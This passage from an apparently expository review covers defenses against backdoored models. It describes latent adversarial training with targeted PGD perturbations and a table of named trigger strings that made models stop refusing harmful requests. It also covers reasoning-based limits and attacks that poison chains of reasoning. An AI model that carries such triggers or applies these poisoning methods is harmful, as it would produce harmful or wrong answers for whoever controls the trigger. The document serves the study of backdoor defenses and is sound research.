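PGD might also find other harmful shifts but never the one the trigger causes. Casper and colleagues used untargeted perturbations, and their results varied a lot. They compared the method with adversarial training on the input, which for text meant perturbing the token embeddings. None of the fine-tuning data contained triggers.

On an ImageNet network, latent training improved the combination of clean accuracy and resistance to patch triggers 68% more than input training did. The advantage was only 1.5% for triggers that were natural features of the picture, and 1.0% for a text classifier. The team also planted eight keyword triggers in Llama 2 7B, each of which made the model produce a nonsense string. Latent training removed these backdoors better than input training when the model was fine-tuned on one collection of conversations, but worse with another. With some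 settings, latent training, input training and random perturbations all made the backdoors stronger.

Sheshadri and colleagues obtained better results with targeted perturbations, which push the model toward a particular kind of bad answer. The defender has to know roughly what the planted behavior is, but not the trigger:

1. Take a prompt with one harmless and one harmful answer.
2. Run PGD on the activations in four layers to make the harmful answer more probable.
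3. Update the weights so that the model prefers the harmless answer despite the perturbation.
4. Between these updates, train on ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

They tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted keyword triggers that made the models stop refusing harmful requests. For comparison, they used direct preference optimization without perturbations, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives the scores for four of the five models.

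| Trigger | With trigger, before repair | With trigger, preference training only | With trigger, latent perturbations added | No trigger, latent perturbations added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

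Preference training alone did little against the apple juice trigger and strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model. Adding latent perturbations helped greatly in every case and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but this seems premature. The repaired models still scored lower with the trigger than without it, by almost 4 points for apple juice, so the triggers probably kept some effect. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the team didn't test the method on the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. The defender also knew to look for harmful answers, and perturbations aimed at those might miss a backdoor that produces gibberish or subtly insecure code.

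### Does reasoning protect a model?

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might help them detect that something is wrong. In 2026, Corallo and colleagues studied whether reasoning mitigates backdoors, but their models were image classifiers combined with fixed logical rules. In one task, a network reads a handwritten digit and a program adds it to a second digit that the attacker can't change.

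The rules limited what the attacker could achieve. Suppose that the target sum is 13 and the trigger always makes the network read a 7. The sum is then 13 only when the other digit is 6, about one time in ten. In general, if $z$ is what the network reads, $c$ the part that the attacker can't change and $K$ the rule, the success rate for target $y^*$ can be at most

$$\max_z \Pr_c\big[K(z, c) = y^*\big]$$

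as long as the trigger always has the same effect on the network. The BadNets attack succeeded 10.1% of the time for a sum of 13, compared with 99.9% for a network without the rules. When the task was multiplication, it never succeeded for 13, which isn't the product of two digits. It succeeded 99.9% of the time for 0, because reading a 0 makes every product 0.

The rules hardly helped when the attacker only wanted a wrong sum, and BadNets succeeded 92.6% of the time. The network had still learned the trigger, and the rules blocked only impossible answers. A language model that answers open-ended questions has no comparable list of impossible outputs, so the result is weak evidence about chains of reasoning.

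In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) poisoned only the reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter language model's fine-tuning data, leaving the questions and final answers correct. The poisoned reasoning contained a false claim that one math problem was equivalent to another, followed by a solution to the wrong problem. The trigger was the problem itself, not an added phrase.

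With 280 poisoned examples, the false step appeared in 63.75% of the model's chains of reasoning on the trigger problems, but only 14% of its answers followed it. Foerster and colleagues give two reasons for this gap. The model often identified the inconsistency and returned to a correct method. It also tended to return to its normal logic at the marker that opens the final answer, as if the written reasoning had little influence on that answer.

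This offers some protection against an attacker who poisons only the reasoning. It is weaker evidence about ordinary backdoors, because the training data here kept teaching the model correct final answers. Foerster and colleagues describe an earlier attack, ShadowCoT, that put a trigger in the prompt and corrupted both the reasoning and the answer. The model then reasoned coherently to wrong conclusions. Another attack trained a model to skip its reasoning whenever the trigger appeared, so it had no chance to correct itself.
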